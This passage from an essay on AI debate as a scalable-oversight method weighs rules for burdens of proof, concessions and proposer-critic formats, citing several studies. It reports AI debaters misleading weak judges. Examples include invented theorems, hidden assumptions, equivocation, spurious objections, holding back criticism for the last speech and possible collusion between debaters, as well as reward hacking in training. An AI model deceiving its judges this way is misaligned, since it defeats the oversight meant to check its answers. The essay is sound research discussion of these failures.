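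Each debater then decides which of the opponent's objections to cede and which to challenge. A debater who cedes an objection adds it to their own argument. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues had not decided who should pick the objection, so they chose the harder test and let the dishonest debater pick. The honest debater therefore has to be ready to win on any objection still in dispute.

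The rounds continue until the debate reaches a maximum depth or nobody challenges an objection. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. A debater caught lying or misleading should therefore lose, and the judge can treat as true any claim that both debaters accept. If the debate stopped before the maximum depth, the judge should also assume that ceded objections are more likely than not to be valid, and that claims nobody attacked have no obvious objections. These instructions put a burden of refutation on both debaters, though Barnes and colleagues don't describe them that way.

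They illustrate the rules with the question of how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater says nine.

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection | Count that nobody disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 primes up to 20 | 8 | None yet |
| 2 | 5 primes up to 10 | 4 | 4 primes from 11 to 20 |
| 3 | 2 primes between 5 and 10 | 1 | 3 primes up to 5 |

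In the first round the dishonest debater has the burden of supporting the number nine, and any two counts that add up to nine must include a wrong one, in this case five primes up to 10. Once the dishonest debater has written this down, the honest debater has the burden of refuting it, because the judge would accept it if it went unchallenged. The honest debater objects that there are only four. The dishonest debater then has to respond, and challenges the objection because conceding would leave their own counts adding up to eight.

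The same thing happens in the second round. The dishonest debater has to support the number five and splits it into three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two from 6 to 10, which is not. The honest debater has to find the wrong count and object to it. In the third round, neither debater has to do much, because the judge can check the numbers from 6 to 10 and see that only 7 is prime. The honest debater wins the debate, although the judge never checked the other two counts.

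The dishonest debater relies on the ambiguity of "between 5 and 10." If the range includes 5, it does contain two primes, but the argument counts 5 twice. Before objecting, the honest debater questions a copy of the dishonest debater, which answers that the range means more than 5 and at most 10. If the copy had said the range includes 5, the honest debater would have objected that the two counts don't support the total.

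### How much a concession proves

The assumption that one debater is perfectly honest will often be false, especially early in training. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy if an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time before a judge who makes this assumption, however badly the judge rules when both debaters lie. They admit that the assumption could make training harder, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty may give no credit for lying less.

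In the discussion that abramdemski started, Christiano, who worked on the 2020 rules, stated the default more generally. If a debate has no time left, the judge should make a best guess. If time is left and nobody challenges anything, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended every statement for the rest of the debate. The strength of this inference depends on how much time is left, and Christiano wrote that it "will mean nothing if there is no remaining time".

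Under this rule, Ada's claim about the deck in the bridge debate would stand, because she made it in her opening speech and Ben had later turns to attack it. The judge would give almost no weight to Ben's complaint about the deck in the last speech. If the deck is too weak, a defender of the view can reply that losing the debate in training teaches Ben to check the deck next time. A judge who rejected every unproved step would have ruled for Ben, who would then have learned nothing about finding flaws.

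abramdemski had two main objections. One was the advantage of speaking last, which Christiano's rule mostly removes by giving last words no special weight. The other objection is that a debater who has to defend each claim may prefer to make as few as possible. abramdemski imagines one who says that the sum of the list is 92 and refuses to break it down, because every further claim is something for the opponent to attack. Christiano answered that a debater who justifies an answer should beat one who neither justifies their own nor challenges the other's. The default therefore needs a burden of production underneath it, or a bare assertion could win.

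Barnes and colleagues were also fairly sure that they had told judges to read too much into concessions. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, which would fall to 88% if they conceded a certain objection and to 85% if they challenged it. They should concede, although the judge would probably have rejected the objection. The dishonest debater also gains by raising it, since their chance of winning rises from 10% to 12%. The judge, following the instructions, then assumes that the objection was more likely than not valid, when it had a 15% chance of succeeding. How much a concession proves depends on when debaters choose to concede, which depends in turn on how much judges think concessions prove. Barnes and colleagues didn't have a solution to this.

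### What the view needs to be true

The default that a claim stands until it is refuted works only if the honest debater can find the flaw in a false claim. In the primes debate, this just meant counting. Irving and colleagues assume that the debaters are about equally strong, and they would use the same model for both. Even so, they worry about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so that one of them can win by going back to lying. The guarantee in doubly-efficient debate covers only tasks whose full record a person could check, given enough time. The default fails on long wrong arguments in which neither debater can find the faulty step. For these, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) replaces it with a rule that rejects arguments too sensitive to small errors.

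A critic can sometimes catch a lie without knowing where it is. In an example from Li and colleagues, a statistical assumption is justified if most published papers on it support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the assumption is not justified, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted as support. Bob, the critic, therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of those at random. If the debate goes through five levels of claims like this, his chance of following a lie all the way to the bottom may be only about one in a thousand, so he would need around 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of catching her at least once. That is far less work than checking everything, since 99 papers at each level make about 9.5 billion branches. But a single debate in which Bob finds nothing is hardly any evidence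 for Alice's claim.

The honest debater also has to be able to state the flaw within the rules and the space allowed. Irving and colleagues tested a game in which two AI players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier, which had to choose between the digits they claimed. With six pixels in total, the honest player won 88.9% of the games, whereas the classifier was right only 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random. The liar won mostly by falsely claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player couldn't refute an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 has ink.

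The liar also had to name its digit in advance. When it didn't have to, and could win on any wrong guess, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4%. Barnes and colleagues found a similar problem in verbal debates, where a debater could change what a term meant. One debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice when defending the extra displacement, but the ice and its air when defending the spill. An opponent could point out the switch, but often couldn't explain it successfully in 250 characters to a judge who was new to the subject. This was the main reason Barnes and colleagues introduced questions to copies of a debater.

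Finally, the judge has to understand the refutation. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that runs to thousands of pages in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debate narrows to whether one line follows from three others, all full of technical terms. If Alice accepts the three lines and denies the fourth, a judge who knows basic logic can see that she is wrong. She can't reject the earlier lines instead, because she accepted everything before the lemma when she said the first mistake was there. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about relying on this, and they left the question of whether people can judge statements containing words they don't understand to experiments.

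They also point out that an honest debater's argument may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. The 2020 instructions deal with this by telling the judge to treat as true whatever both debaters accept. That works if at least one of them is right. But two copies of the same model will probably share some false beliefs, and neither will challenge them.

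## The view that a claim counts only when it is proved

A judge who counts no claim until a debater has proved it can guard against mistakes that both debaters share. Under this rule, neither Ada nor Ben has made a case in the bridge debate, so the judge would end it without a verdict.

Michael and colleagues describe this rule as a fallback. If debates turn out to be confusing or impossible to settle, they write, judges can decide only those in which one side has positively proved its argument. They accept that this gives up some of the power of the original proposal, in which a debater's failure to refute a claim could be reliable proof of it. They hope to move towards the original rule as debaters improve and judges get better at estimating debaters' skill.

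### Reasons to demand proof

An opponent's silence is weak evidence for a claim if the opponent often misses things, and a judge who treats unanswered claims as true will accept any false claim the opponent fails to answer. In the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story 46% of the time and had failed to respond to the other side 21% of the time. These percentages come from only about two dozen debates, but most of the debaters had experience of competitive debating, and all of them could consult the story.

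Another reason to count a claim only when it is proved comes from training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model answer programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judge whether it was right. They argue that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In three of their five model pairings, judges endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often in debate than in consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often in both.

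The second mistake, rejecting right answers, is harmless only if it happens more or less at random. A judge who always rejects long proofs and accepts short ones will teach the model to avoid long proofs, including the correct ones.

Google DeepMind researchers trained a model under such a rule in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). On competition-style mathematics problems, one copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution, another copy, Bob, criticised it, and a weaker model acted as judge. The judge could accept standard undergraduate facts without proof. If Alice cited an advanced theorem, a paper or a competition solution without proving it in full, the judge had to count her solution as incorrect, even if the theorem was real and her final answer was right. Kenton and colleagues do not call this a burden of proof, but it works as one,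 and it applies whether or not Bob objects.

The rule stops an easy kind of bluff. The judge's instructions include a warning that Alice might cite results that do not exist. She can invent a theorem in one line, and Bob, who has no search tool, cannot show that nobody ever proved it.

The judge still has to notice that a step needs proof. Kenton and colleagues gave the same instruction to the judge in training runs without Bob, and Alice learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first, which gives 128 orders. But the secretary might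 have typed letter 9 already, or might receive it after typing some of the other letters, and the right answer is 704. The judge repeated Alice's assumption as if it were part of the problem and ruled for her.

The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer during training when Bob was present. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him.

### Withholding a verdict

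Michael and colleagues asked their judges for probabilities partly so that a judge who had learned nothing useful could stay near 50% instead of deciding. They hope that debate will then "fail gracefully", leaving a question open when it is too hard for the debate instead of making the judge confident in a wrong answer.

Probabilities also make bluffing less rewarding. Suppose a debater makes an unsupported claim that moves an undecided judge from 50% to 55% in that debater's favor. The debater would win the whole debate if the judge had to name a winner, but gains only five percentage points if the judge reports a probability.

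The logarithmic scores in the New York University experiment discourage bigger bluffs. Suppose the judge gives the debater's answer a 50% chance of being right, and a bold lie would move that to 99% if it works and to 1% if the opponent exposes it. The debater scores −1 without the lie, almost 0 if the lie works and −6.6 if it fails, so lying raises the expected score only if the lie works more than 85% of the time. If the debater's reward were the judge's probability, lying would raise the expected reward whenever the lie worked more than half the time.

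A drawback of these scores is that their total varies. It is −2 when the judge is at 50% and −6.7 when the judge is at 99%, so two debaters who could coordinate would do best by keeping the judge undecided. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, warn that debaters gain a reason to collude when one side's gain is no longer the other's loss. Kenton and colleagues avoided this by sampling the judge eight times, rewarding Alice with the share of votes she won and giving Bob the rest. But that reward rises in proportion to the judge's support, so it lacks the extra penalty for a failed bluff.

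Withholding a verdict also requires a judge who can tell when the evidence is weak. In human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident in an answer were right only 88% of the time. They lost at least 4.3 points for each mistake at that confidence, whereas an undecided judge loses 1. In consultancy with human experts, and in both conditions with GPT-4, judges averaged between −1.16 and −1.24 after deductions for extra rounds. Michael and colleagues point out that these judges would have done better by flipping a coin at the start. Only the judges of human debates did better than a coin flip, averaging −0.89.

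### Arguments too long to write out

If a claim counts only when a debater has proved it, the debater has to write down the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could build long wrong arguments in which neither side could find the faulty step. A commenter suggested that both debaters begin by writing out a detailed argument in language the judge understands. Either could then quote a passage from the other's text as unsupported, and the other would have to quote the sentences that supported it. Barnes replied that this works only when the full argument is short enough to write down.

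Barnes said this limits debate to the complexity class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin, who can solve any problem, writes a single proof no longer than some fixed power of the question's length. Arthur has limited time, but he can toss coins to decide what to check, and he accepts or rejects the proof with a small chance of error. In theory, a debate in which unrefuted claims stand can reach the larger class PSPACE.

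Some claims are much longer to prove in writing than to test in a debate. Suppose Alice claims that a certain first move guarantees her a win, in a board game that lasts 20 turns with ten possible moves on each. Unless she finds a shortcut, a written proof has to include her answer to every combination of moves Bob could make on his ten turns, which comes to ten billion lines of play. In a debate, Bob plays the replies he thinks are strongest, and the judge watches one game of 20 moves. If Bob plays perfectly and still loses, Alice's claim is true.

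The limit matters outside mathematics too. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they can prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. An expert's confidence may come from having seen hundreds of similar cases, which is hard to turn into an argument. When Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments about physics problems, they had listed about 30 claims before they were halfway through. Suppose a complete argument has 60 claims and fails if any of them is false. A judge who is 99% sure of each claim and treats them as independent should be only 55% sure of the conclusion. A judge who demanded proof would leave the question open, even if the expert was right.

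Barnes nevertheless called the commenter's suggestion close to how she imagined people would run debate in practice. Elasky repeats both of her points in a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 forum post about what AI researchers could learn from competitive debating. For debates in ordinary prose, Elasky adds a rule that each side has to lay out its case completely, and later speeches can make a new argument only in response to something new. This would stop a critic from saving the best objection for a last speech that nobody can answer. Under this rule, Ada would have had to quote the deck's rating in her opening speech, and the judge would have ignored a complaint that Ben saved until the end.

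Requiring debaters to write everything out may also be less limiting than the comparison with PSPACE suggests, because that result assumes unlimited computing power, which real debaters do not have. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater is limited to polynomial time, developers can trust a debate's conclusions only on questions in MA, whichever default the judge uses. Alice already writes out her whole argument in the doubly-efficient protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so for debaters like these the cautious rule mostly means extra reading for the judge.

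### When the true answer takes longer to show

Demanding proof can also favour one side of a question. Kovařík and Carey study this with a simple model called feature debate. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is about some function of those values. The debaters can see every feature. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one value at a time until each has revealed N. The judge starts out knowing how likely each possible world is, and updates on the revealed values to estimate the answer. The debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins.

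Debaters in this model never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. They can mislead the judge only by choosing what to reveal.

Suppose every feature is 0 or 1, and the question is whether the first K features all equal 1. If they do, the honest debater has to reveal all K of them to prove it, while the opponent can avoid helping by revealing irrelevant features. A judge who treats each feature as a fair coin flip and has seen m of the K features gives the true answer probability 2^-(K−m). With K = 6 and four turns for each debater, the honest debater can reveal only four of the six, so the judge's probability is 1/4 and the honest debater loses. Revealing five would produce a tie, and only revealing all six would win.

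Kovařík and Carey prove that the best-argued answer is the true one whenever the question depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them. If the question depends on N + 1 features, the debate can end with an answer that is as wrong as possible.

This judge considers only the revealed features, not why the debaters chose them. The opponent could have won by revealing a single 0. If it would always reveal a 0 when there was one, then its failure to do so proves that all six features are 1, and the honest debater wins without revealing anything.

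But a suspicious judge should ask why the other debater revealed those four features. Six coin flips can come out in 64 ways, and 22 of them include at least four 1s. A dishonest debater could therefore show four 1s in 21 worlds where the answer is false. The table shows how the judge's belief changes as the judge gives more weight to the possibility that the debater chose which features to reveal.

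| What the judge takes into account | Belief that all six features are 1 |
|---|---|
| Four of the six features are 1 | 25% |
| The debater picked which four to reveal | 5% |
| The opponent would also reveal a 0, if there were one, 90% of the time | 32% |
| The opponent would do so 99% of the time | 83% |
| The opponent would always do so | 100% |

The honest debater wins only if the judge thinks the opponent would reveal a 0 more than about 95% of the time. If the opponent were as careless as the human debaters in the New York University experiment, the judge would be right to give silence much less weight.

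The example is a worst case. All six features are 1 in only one of the 64 worlds, so a judge who always said no would usually be right. But most parts of a real bridge are sound, so a judge who starts by giving each part an even chance of being sound is too pessimistic.

Reporting probabilities does not solve this problem. If K is 20 and the honest debater can show only ten features, the judge's belief in the true answer is about 0.1%. The judge is confidently wrong because their initial belief already favoured the false answer. Withholding works better if the question is whether the number of 1s among the K features is odd. Until the judge has seen all K, the answer is a 50–50 guess, so the judge learns nothing but is not misled.

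A dishonest debater can also stall with true evidence. Kovařík and Carey describe questions in which one feature seems to settle the answer unless the honest debater spends a turn revealing another feature that cancels it. They also show that revealing the cancelling evidence may take several turns. For example, Ben might quote one genuine report of a crack in one of the girders, and Ada might then need three quotations, from the repair record, the welder's certificate and the inspection that followed, to show that the crack doesn't matter.

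### The reply from the other default

People who would let a claim stand until it is refuted can reply that judges almost never see a complete proof. In the New York University experiment, human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. The next paragraph could have contradicted any quotation, and the judge had to rely on the opponent to point this out. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than two human debaters combined (402 characters compared with 362), but their judges were right only 74% of the time, compared with 84% in debate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant needs more evidence because the claims alone are untrustworthy, whereas a claim in a debate gains credibility when the opponent cannot refute it. A judge who ignored this credibility would lose much of the benefit of having a second debater.

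Demanding proof may also reward critics who only raise doubts. In early runs, before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of Bob's critiques, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost all problems. They attribute this to the judge's bias towards long text, and also cite the experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Neither result shows that a strict burden on the proposer caused the problem. But leaving the judge unconvinced is easier than proving an error, so training will push a critic towards raising doubts if that is enough to win.

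A cautious judge, who accepts only proved claims, rejects or leaves open true answers that take a long time to prove, such as the claim that every part of a bridge is sound, and answers that experts know from experience but cannot spell out. A judge who accepts unrefuted claims accepts false answers when the opponent cannot find the flaw, cannot explain it to the judge, or does not believe it is a flaw.

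The choice of default matters much less when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, such as the pros and cons of buying a car. Kovařík and Carey show that the judge can then add up the arguments' strengths. Each debater does best by revealing its strongest evidence, and the judge's estimate is off only by the difference in strength between the evidence each side had not yet presented. That difference is small if both sides run out of strong points before they run out of turns.

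## Equal burdens, or different burdens for proposer and critic

The designer of a debate also has to decide whether both debaters carry the same burdens, whichever default the judge uses for unsettled claims. The rules could require Ben to build his own case that the lorry cannot cross the bridge and defend it against Ada, or only to find faults in her case. OpenAI researchers settled on equal burdens in 2020. The teams that trained or tested AI debaters in 2026 mostly chose unequal burdens, with a proposer who offers an answer and a critic who attacks it.

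### Why both sides might build a case

Barnes and colleagues favoured equal burdens partly because honest debaters in their physics experiments struggled when they could only attack. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger also worried about the difference between building arguments and attacking them, a known problem in competitive policy debate at American schools and universities. Speaking first or last might also be an advantage. Barnes and colleagues therefore wanted both debaters to make a constructive argument, attack the other's, and move at the same time, and they designed their claim-and-objection rules accordingly. The New York University experiment had simultaneous openings for a similar reason.

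In the debate about the melting ice cube, an honest debater who presents their own case can start by arguing from weight, and the dishonest debater then has to find a fault in a sound argument. Equal burdens also make it harder for a debater to attack everything without making any claims that the opponent could refute.

Two debaters with equal burdens need different answers to defend. Experimenters can assign a right answer and a wrong one, but if the debaters choose for themselves, two copies of the same model will often choose the same answer. They have nothing to argue about, and the judge learns little about whether they are right. In a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Ethan Elasky said the format of an earlier experiment with two proposers did not seem to reward interaction.

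The same rules can also place unequal burdens on the two sides. If the question is whether a computer program works, one side has to show that it works on every input, while the other needs only one input on which it fails. A reader of the 2020 rules passed on a suggestion from the researcher Scott Garrabrant that might help, which is to use the same simultaneous procedure to compare any two claims, X and Y, instead of X and its denial. Each debater would then have a definite claim to defend, but somebody would still have to come up with a good Y.

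Showing a judge two answers side by side does not help by itself. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to a mathematics problem, without any critic, and rewarded the one the judge preferred. The model learned to fool the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. This is only weak evidence about equal debates, because neither solution came with an attack on the other, but it does suggest that the attacks matter more than the comparison.

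### A proposer and a critic

In a propose-critique-decide debate, one debater proposes an answer, the other criticises it, and the judge decides whether the proposal is right. Longer versions let the proposer reply. Neither debater has to defend a wrong answer on purpose, and the format works on open-ended questions without a list of possible answers. The proposer has the burden of persuasion, although the studies don't use that term, and the critic doesn't have to establish a rival answer.

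Kenton and colleagues defend this inequality in a post about their training experiment. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Bob's criticisms exist to make Alice's reward accurate, so it doesn't matter much if he lies. They compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Bob also sees Alice's solution before he writes, whereas she has to write one that will survive criticisms she hasn't seen. They regard this as conservative, because Alice has to be overwhelmingly convincing from the start.

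Bob's burden is less clear. Under that experiment's instructions, Alice wins if her final answer is correct, even if her reasoning is not (unless she relies on an advanced result without proving it). So Bob can expose a false step and still deserve to lose. A judge who accepts his criticism can no longer trust Alice's derivation and may have to solve the problem alone to find out whether her answer is right. Kenton and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study, since checking one step is far easier than solving the whole problem. In the recursive protocols, by contrast, a false step loses the debate.

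### Saving the best objection for last

A critic who speaks last has a reason to hold objections back. Suppose a weak objection persuades the judge 70% of the time if nobody answers it and 20% of the time if the proposer does, while a sound objection with no good answer persuades the judge 95% of the time whenever the critic raises it. The critic then does much better by saving a weak objection for the final speech and no worse by saving a sound one, so the judge can't tell from the timing which kind it is.

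*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, describes a propose-critique-decide experiment in which critics learned to withhold their most valuable criticism until the last turn. The experiment was presented at MATS, an AI safety research programme. The post recommends borrowing rules from policy debate, in which a two-person affirmative team defends a proposition against a negative team.

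A policy debate has four constructive speeches followed by four rebuttals, with a cross-examination after each constructive speech. Debaters can introduce new arguments only in the constructive speeches, and the judge ignores any that first appear at the end. The affirmative team has the burden of proving the proposition, and in return it speaks first and last. To make this possible, the order flips when the rebuttals begin, so the negative team speaks twice in a row.

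In exchange for speaking last, the affirmative team has less time to respond in the middle of the debate. In the high-school version, constructive speeches last eight minutes and rebuttals five, and the affirmative has only its first rebuttal to answer thirteen minutes of opposing speech. Many competitors speak at about 300 words a minute, so the affirmative may have 1,500 words to answer 3,900. Each team still speaks for 26 minutes in total.

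Elasky's rule that a late argument must respond to something new works much like the policy-debate ban. Both rely on the judge to recognise a new argument, which may be hard. If Ben had complained early on that the engineering file was out of date, he could have presented his closing remark about the deck as an example of that complaint. A critic in training might learn to raise a vague objection in the first speech and make it specific only at the end.

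Another remedy is to have both debaters write their final statements without seeing each other's. Elasky points out that both might then save arguments for the end, so this would also require a rule against new arguments.

Barnes and Christiano introduced "recursion payments", which debaters pay for more debate, to deal with looping. If a random draw decides which debater picks the next sub-question, a dishonest debater can keep picking the same one, and the debate may never reach a claim that the judge can check. Suppose the judge can only check claims ten levels down, and the dishonest debater goes back to the top whenever they get to choose. The honest debater then needs to win ten draws in a row, which takes 2,046 rounds on average.

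With recursion payments, a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. If only one debater is willing to do this, that debater chooses. If both are, a random draw decides, and if neither is, the debate ends. Suppose a win is worth one point and each choice takes away 0.02. Repeating the same question fifty times would cancel out a win, while an honest debater who reaches the tenth level without interruption loses 0.2. The debater who needs more rounds to make their case still loses more points, and that can be the honest one.

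Elasky suggests the same payments as a defence against last-minute objections. Suppose Ben's remark about the deck would cut Ada's chance of winning from 80% to 40%, and one more turn would let her restore it by quoting the deck's rating. She should be willing to pay up to 0.4 points for that turn. If the file instead rated the deck at 25 tonnes, she would have no reason to pay, because quoting the rating wouldn't help her.

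Some replies to the post were sceptical about borrowing from human debate. David Africa, a former champion of parliamentary debating, warned that extra roles and rules make a protocol harder to analyse theoretically and may weaken the benefit of self-play. In self-play, a single model plays every side, so its opponent improves whenever it does. Using specialist speakers would lose some of that benefit. Elasky added that the most competitive human formats have dropped nearly all their rules except the two sides, the speech times and a pre-announced topic that debaters often ignore. The post's reply was that researchers could test the richer protocol against a simpler one, but no one in the discussion reported having done so.

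### How well a rule fixed in advance can do

Economists have studied which rules of debate lead to the fewest wrong verdicts. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, imagine a listener who must choose between two outcomes. Five aspects of the situation each favour one outcome or the other, and the right choice is the one most of them favour. All 32 possible situations are equally likely. Two debaters know all five aspects, but each wants a particular outcome regardless of the facts. They can reveal only aspects that favour their own side, and they can't lie about them. If one debater could reveal three aspects, the listener could always choose correctly, so Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two in the whole debate.

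| Format | Best rule | Expected wrong verdicts in 32 situations |
|---|---|---|
| One debater reveals two aspects | The debater wins if both come from aspects 1 to 3, or if they are 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both debaters reveal one aspect at the same time | The second debater wins if their aspect is next to the first debater's on a circle | 5 |
| One debater reveals an aspect and the other replies with one | The reply has to be a particular aspect, which depends on the opening | 3 |

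The format with equal, simultaneous moves does worst. Under the best sequential rule, the second speaker's burden depends on which aspect the first speaker reveals. Aspect 1 can be answered only with aspect 2, and aspect 3 only with 4. Aspect 2 can be answered with 3 or 5, aspect 4 with 2 or 5, and aspect 5 with 1 or 4.

Suppose the first speaker reveals aspect 1 and the second replies with aspect 3. The second speaker would have revealed aspect 2 if it had been favourable, so the listener can infer that it favours the first speaker. That makes two aspects against one with two unknown, so the first speaker is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% if the listener counted only the revealed aspects and treated the other three as unknown. Neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 is a winning reply to the other, so whoever speaks first wins if the debaters reveal these two aspects in either order.

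People seem to reason a little like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education was improving in the world's capital cities. An opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply with evidence of improvement in one other city. Half of 38 students chose Manila, while Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels were each chosen by no more than 21%. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. Replying with a distant city may suggest that the nearby one wouldn't help.

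The listener has to commit to the rule before the debate. Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* shows that the listener would also have no reason to abandon the three-mistake rule after hearing the arguments, as long as the debaters play their best strategies. But other conventions are stable too. For example, each debater could reveal the first favourable aspect in numerical order, with the listener treating anything skipped as a concession. That convention leads to seven mistakes, so leaving the rule to custom can more than double the errors.

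A good rule may also be hard to put into words. If the five aspects are the five cities and the listener can speak only of "Far East" and "non-Far East" ones, the best sequential rule requires a reply from the same group and leads to seven mistakes. A rule that lets only one debater speak and requires two cities from the same group leads to four. Designers of AI debates write their judges' instructions in ordinary language, so they may face a similar limit.

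Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a debate design that produces no mistakes, in which the roles are as unequal as in propose-critique-decide. The first speaker names three aspects and claims that they are all favourable, without proving any. The second speaker wins only by showing that one of them is not. A first speaker with three favourable aspects can't lose, and one with fewer has to include a false claim. Glazer and Rubinstein set this design aside because they wanted to study how arguments and counterarguments interact.

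The design depends on a critic who never misses a false claim. Suppose the critic overlooks each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. The first speaker has exactly two favourable aspects in 10 of the 32 situations, one in 5 and none in 1, and so has to make one, two or three false claims respectively. The listener is wrong only if the critic misses all of them, which happens with probability (10*q* + 5*q*² + *q*³)/32. That is about 3% if *q* is 10% and 20% if *q* is 50%. The design does at least as well as the best sequential rule does with flawless debaters until *q* reaches about 26%.

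Equal burdens work better when the right side has much more evidence. In an example from *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025), a politician wants to know whether raising minimum wages has tended to help economic productivity. Two biased economists know the historical cases. Of 40 wage increases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which economist has more support and has time to check only four examples from each. Both can easily find four, so asking for them doesn't help the politician tell which side has more evidence.

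The politician can instead announce an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more cases is more likely to have one that fits. In the general version, the judge announces a random ranking of all possible arguments, and the debater who presents the higher-ranked one wins. If each economist presents one example, the economist with 8 cases, who is on the wrong side, has the top-ranked one 20% of the time. If each presents a set of four, that economist has 70 possible sets and the other has 35,960, so the wrong side wins only about 0.2% of the time. Neither economist has to refute anything. The rule works only because the right side has more evidence, and it would favour the wrong side in a case like the bridge if true reports of small cracks outnumbered the repair records.

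Heckett and Conitzer also prove that deciding whether a debate has any error-free rule is NP-complete, even if the judge knows every possible situation and its probability. No known method solves such problems efficiently in every case, so designers can't expect to calculate an error-free rule for a realistic debate.

### What selection did to the roles

Three studies in the summer of 2026 put AI proposers and critics under pressure to win. In one, published in July by Wells and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model, which played both roles, had almost mastered its mathematics problems before training began. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words).

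Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published the second study the same month, explains that answers can improve while verdicts get worse because the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. Suppose correct solutions used to score 0.9 and wrong ones 0.5, and a harsh critic lowers these scores to 0.4 and 0.1. The judge now rejects correct solutions, but they still score higher than wrong ones, so training still favours them.

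Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting from many attempts. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and a weaker judge scored the results. To simulate a more skilful proposer or critic, the researchers picked whichever of several attempts scored best for that side. This took about 52,500 model calls per question and cost about $500. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge, on 28 questions in three areas: programming, visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 test, and proofs in the computer language Lean. The prompts for critiques and rebuttals both included the instruction that the debater was "forbidden from conceding".

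Without a critic, selecting the proposer's highest-scoring solutions made the programming answers less accurate, because the judge gave high scores to wrong solutions. The same selection raised accuracy on the puzzles by 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced the judge's errors on both programming and Lean. A rebuttal by the proposer further improved accuracy on programming and the puzzles, even compared with giving the proposer a larger thinking budget instead.

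The rebuttal did harm on Lean, where the proposer won more debates but was right less often, perhaps because the judge could not run the proofs and had to rely on the proposer's account of what each step did. Policy debate compensates the side with the burden of proof by giving it the last speech, which would probably work badly in this setting.

Selecting better critiques made almost no difference overall. In a follow-up analysis, averaging over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the most damaging ones barely helped, except on programming questions when the proposer could reply. On five of the ten programming questions, though, critics who scored better were also better at finding an input that broke the program.

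In one debate, the proposer gave a wrong formula for the expected number of steps in a random walk on a tree with N branches of length M. Two critics tested it on the tree with two branches of length one, for which the formula gives 6. One critic miscalculated the true value as 6 and told the judge that the formula matched, which left the judge at 59% for the proposer. The other said the true value was 4, and the judge went to zero. The true value is 5, since the walker needs one step to reach the first tip and four more on average to reach the other. The winning critic had chosen a good test but miscalculated the answer, and it is a little alarming that the judge believed it.

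These critics also had no hidden reasoning, so the judge often saw them name several flaws and realise that these were not flaws before finding a real one. By then, the judge was suspicious of them. So a critic with a duty to attack can undermine its own best objection by raising weak ones first. With only 28 questions, and at most 20 attempts to select from, the study is too small to show whether stronger pressure would make a trained critic more useful or more misleading.

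### What training did to the roles

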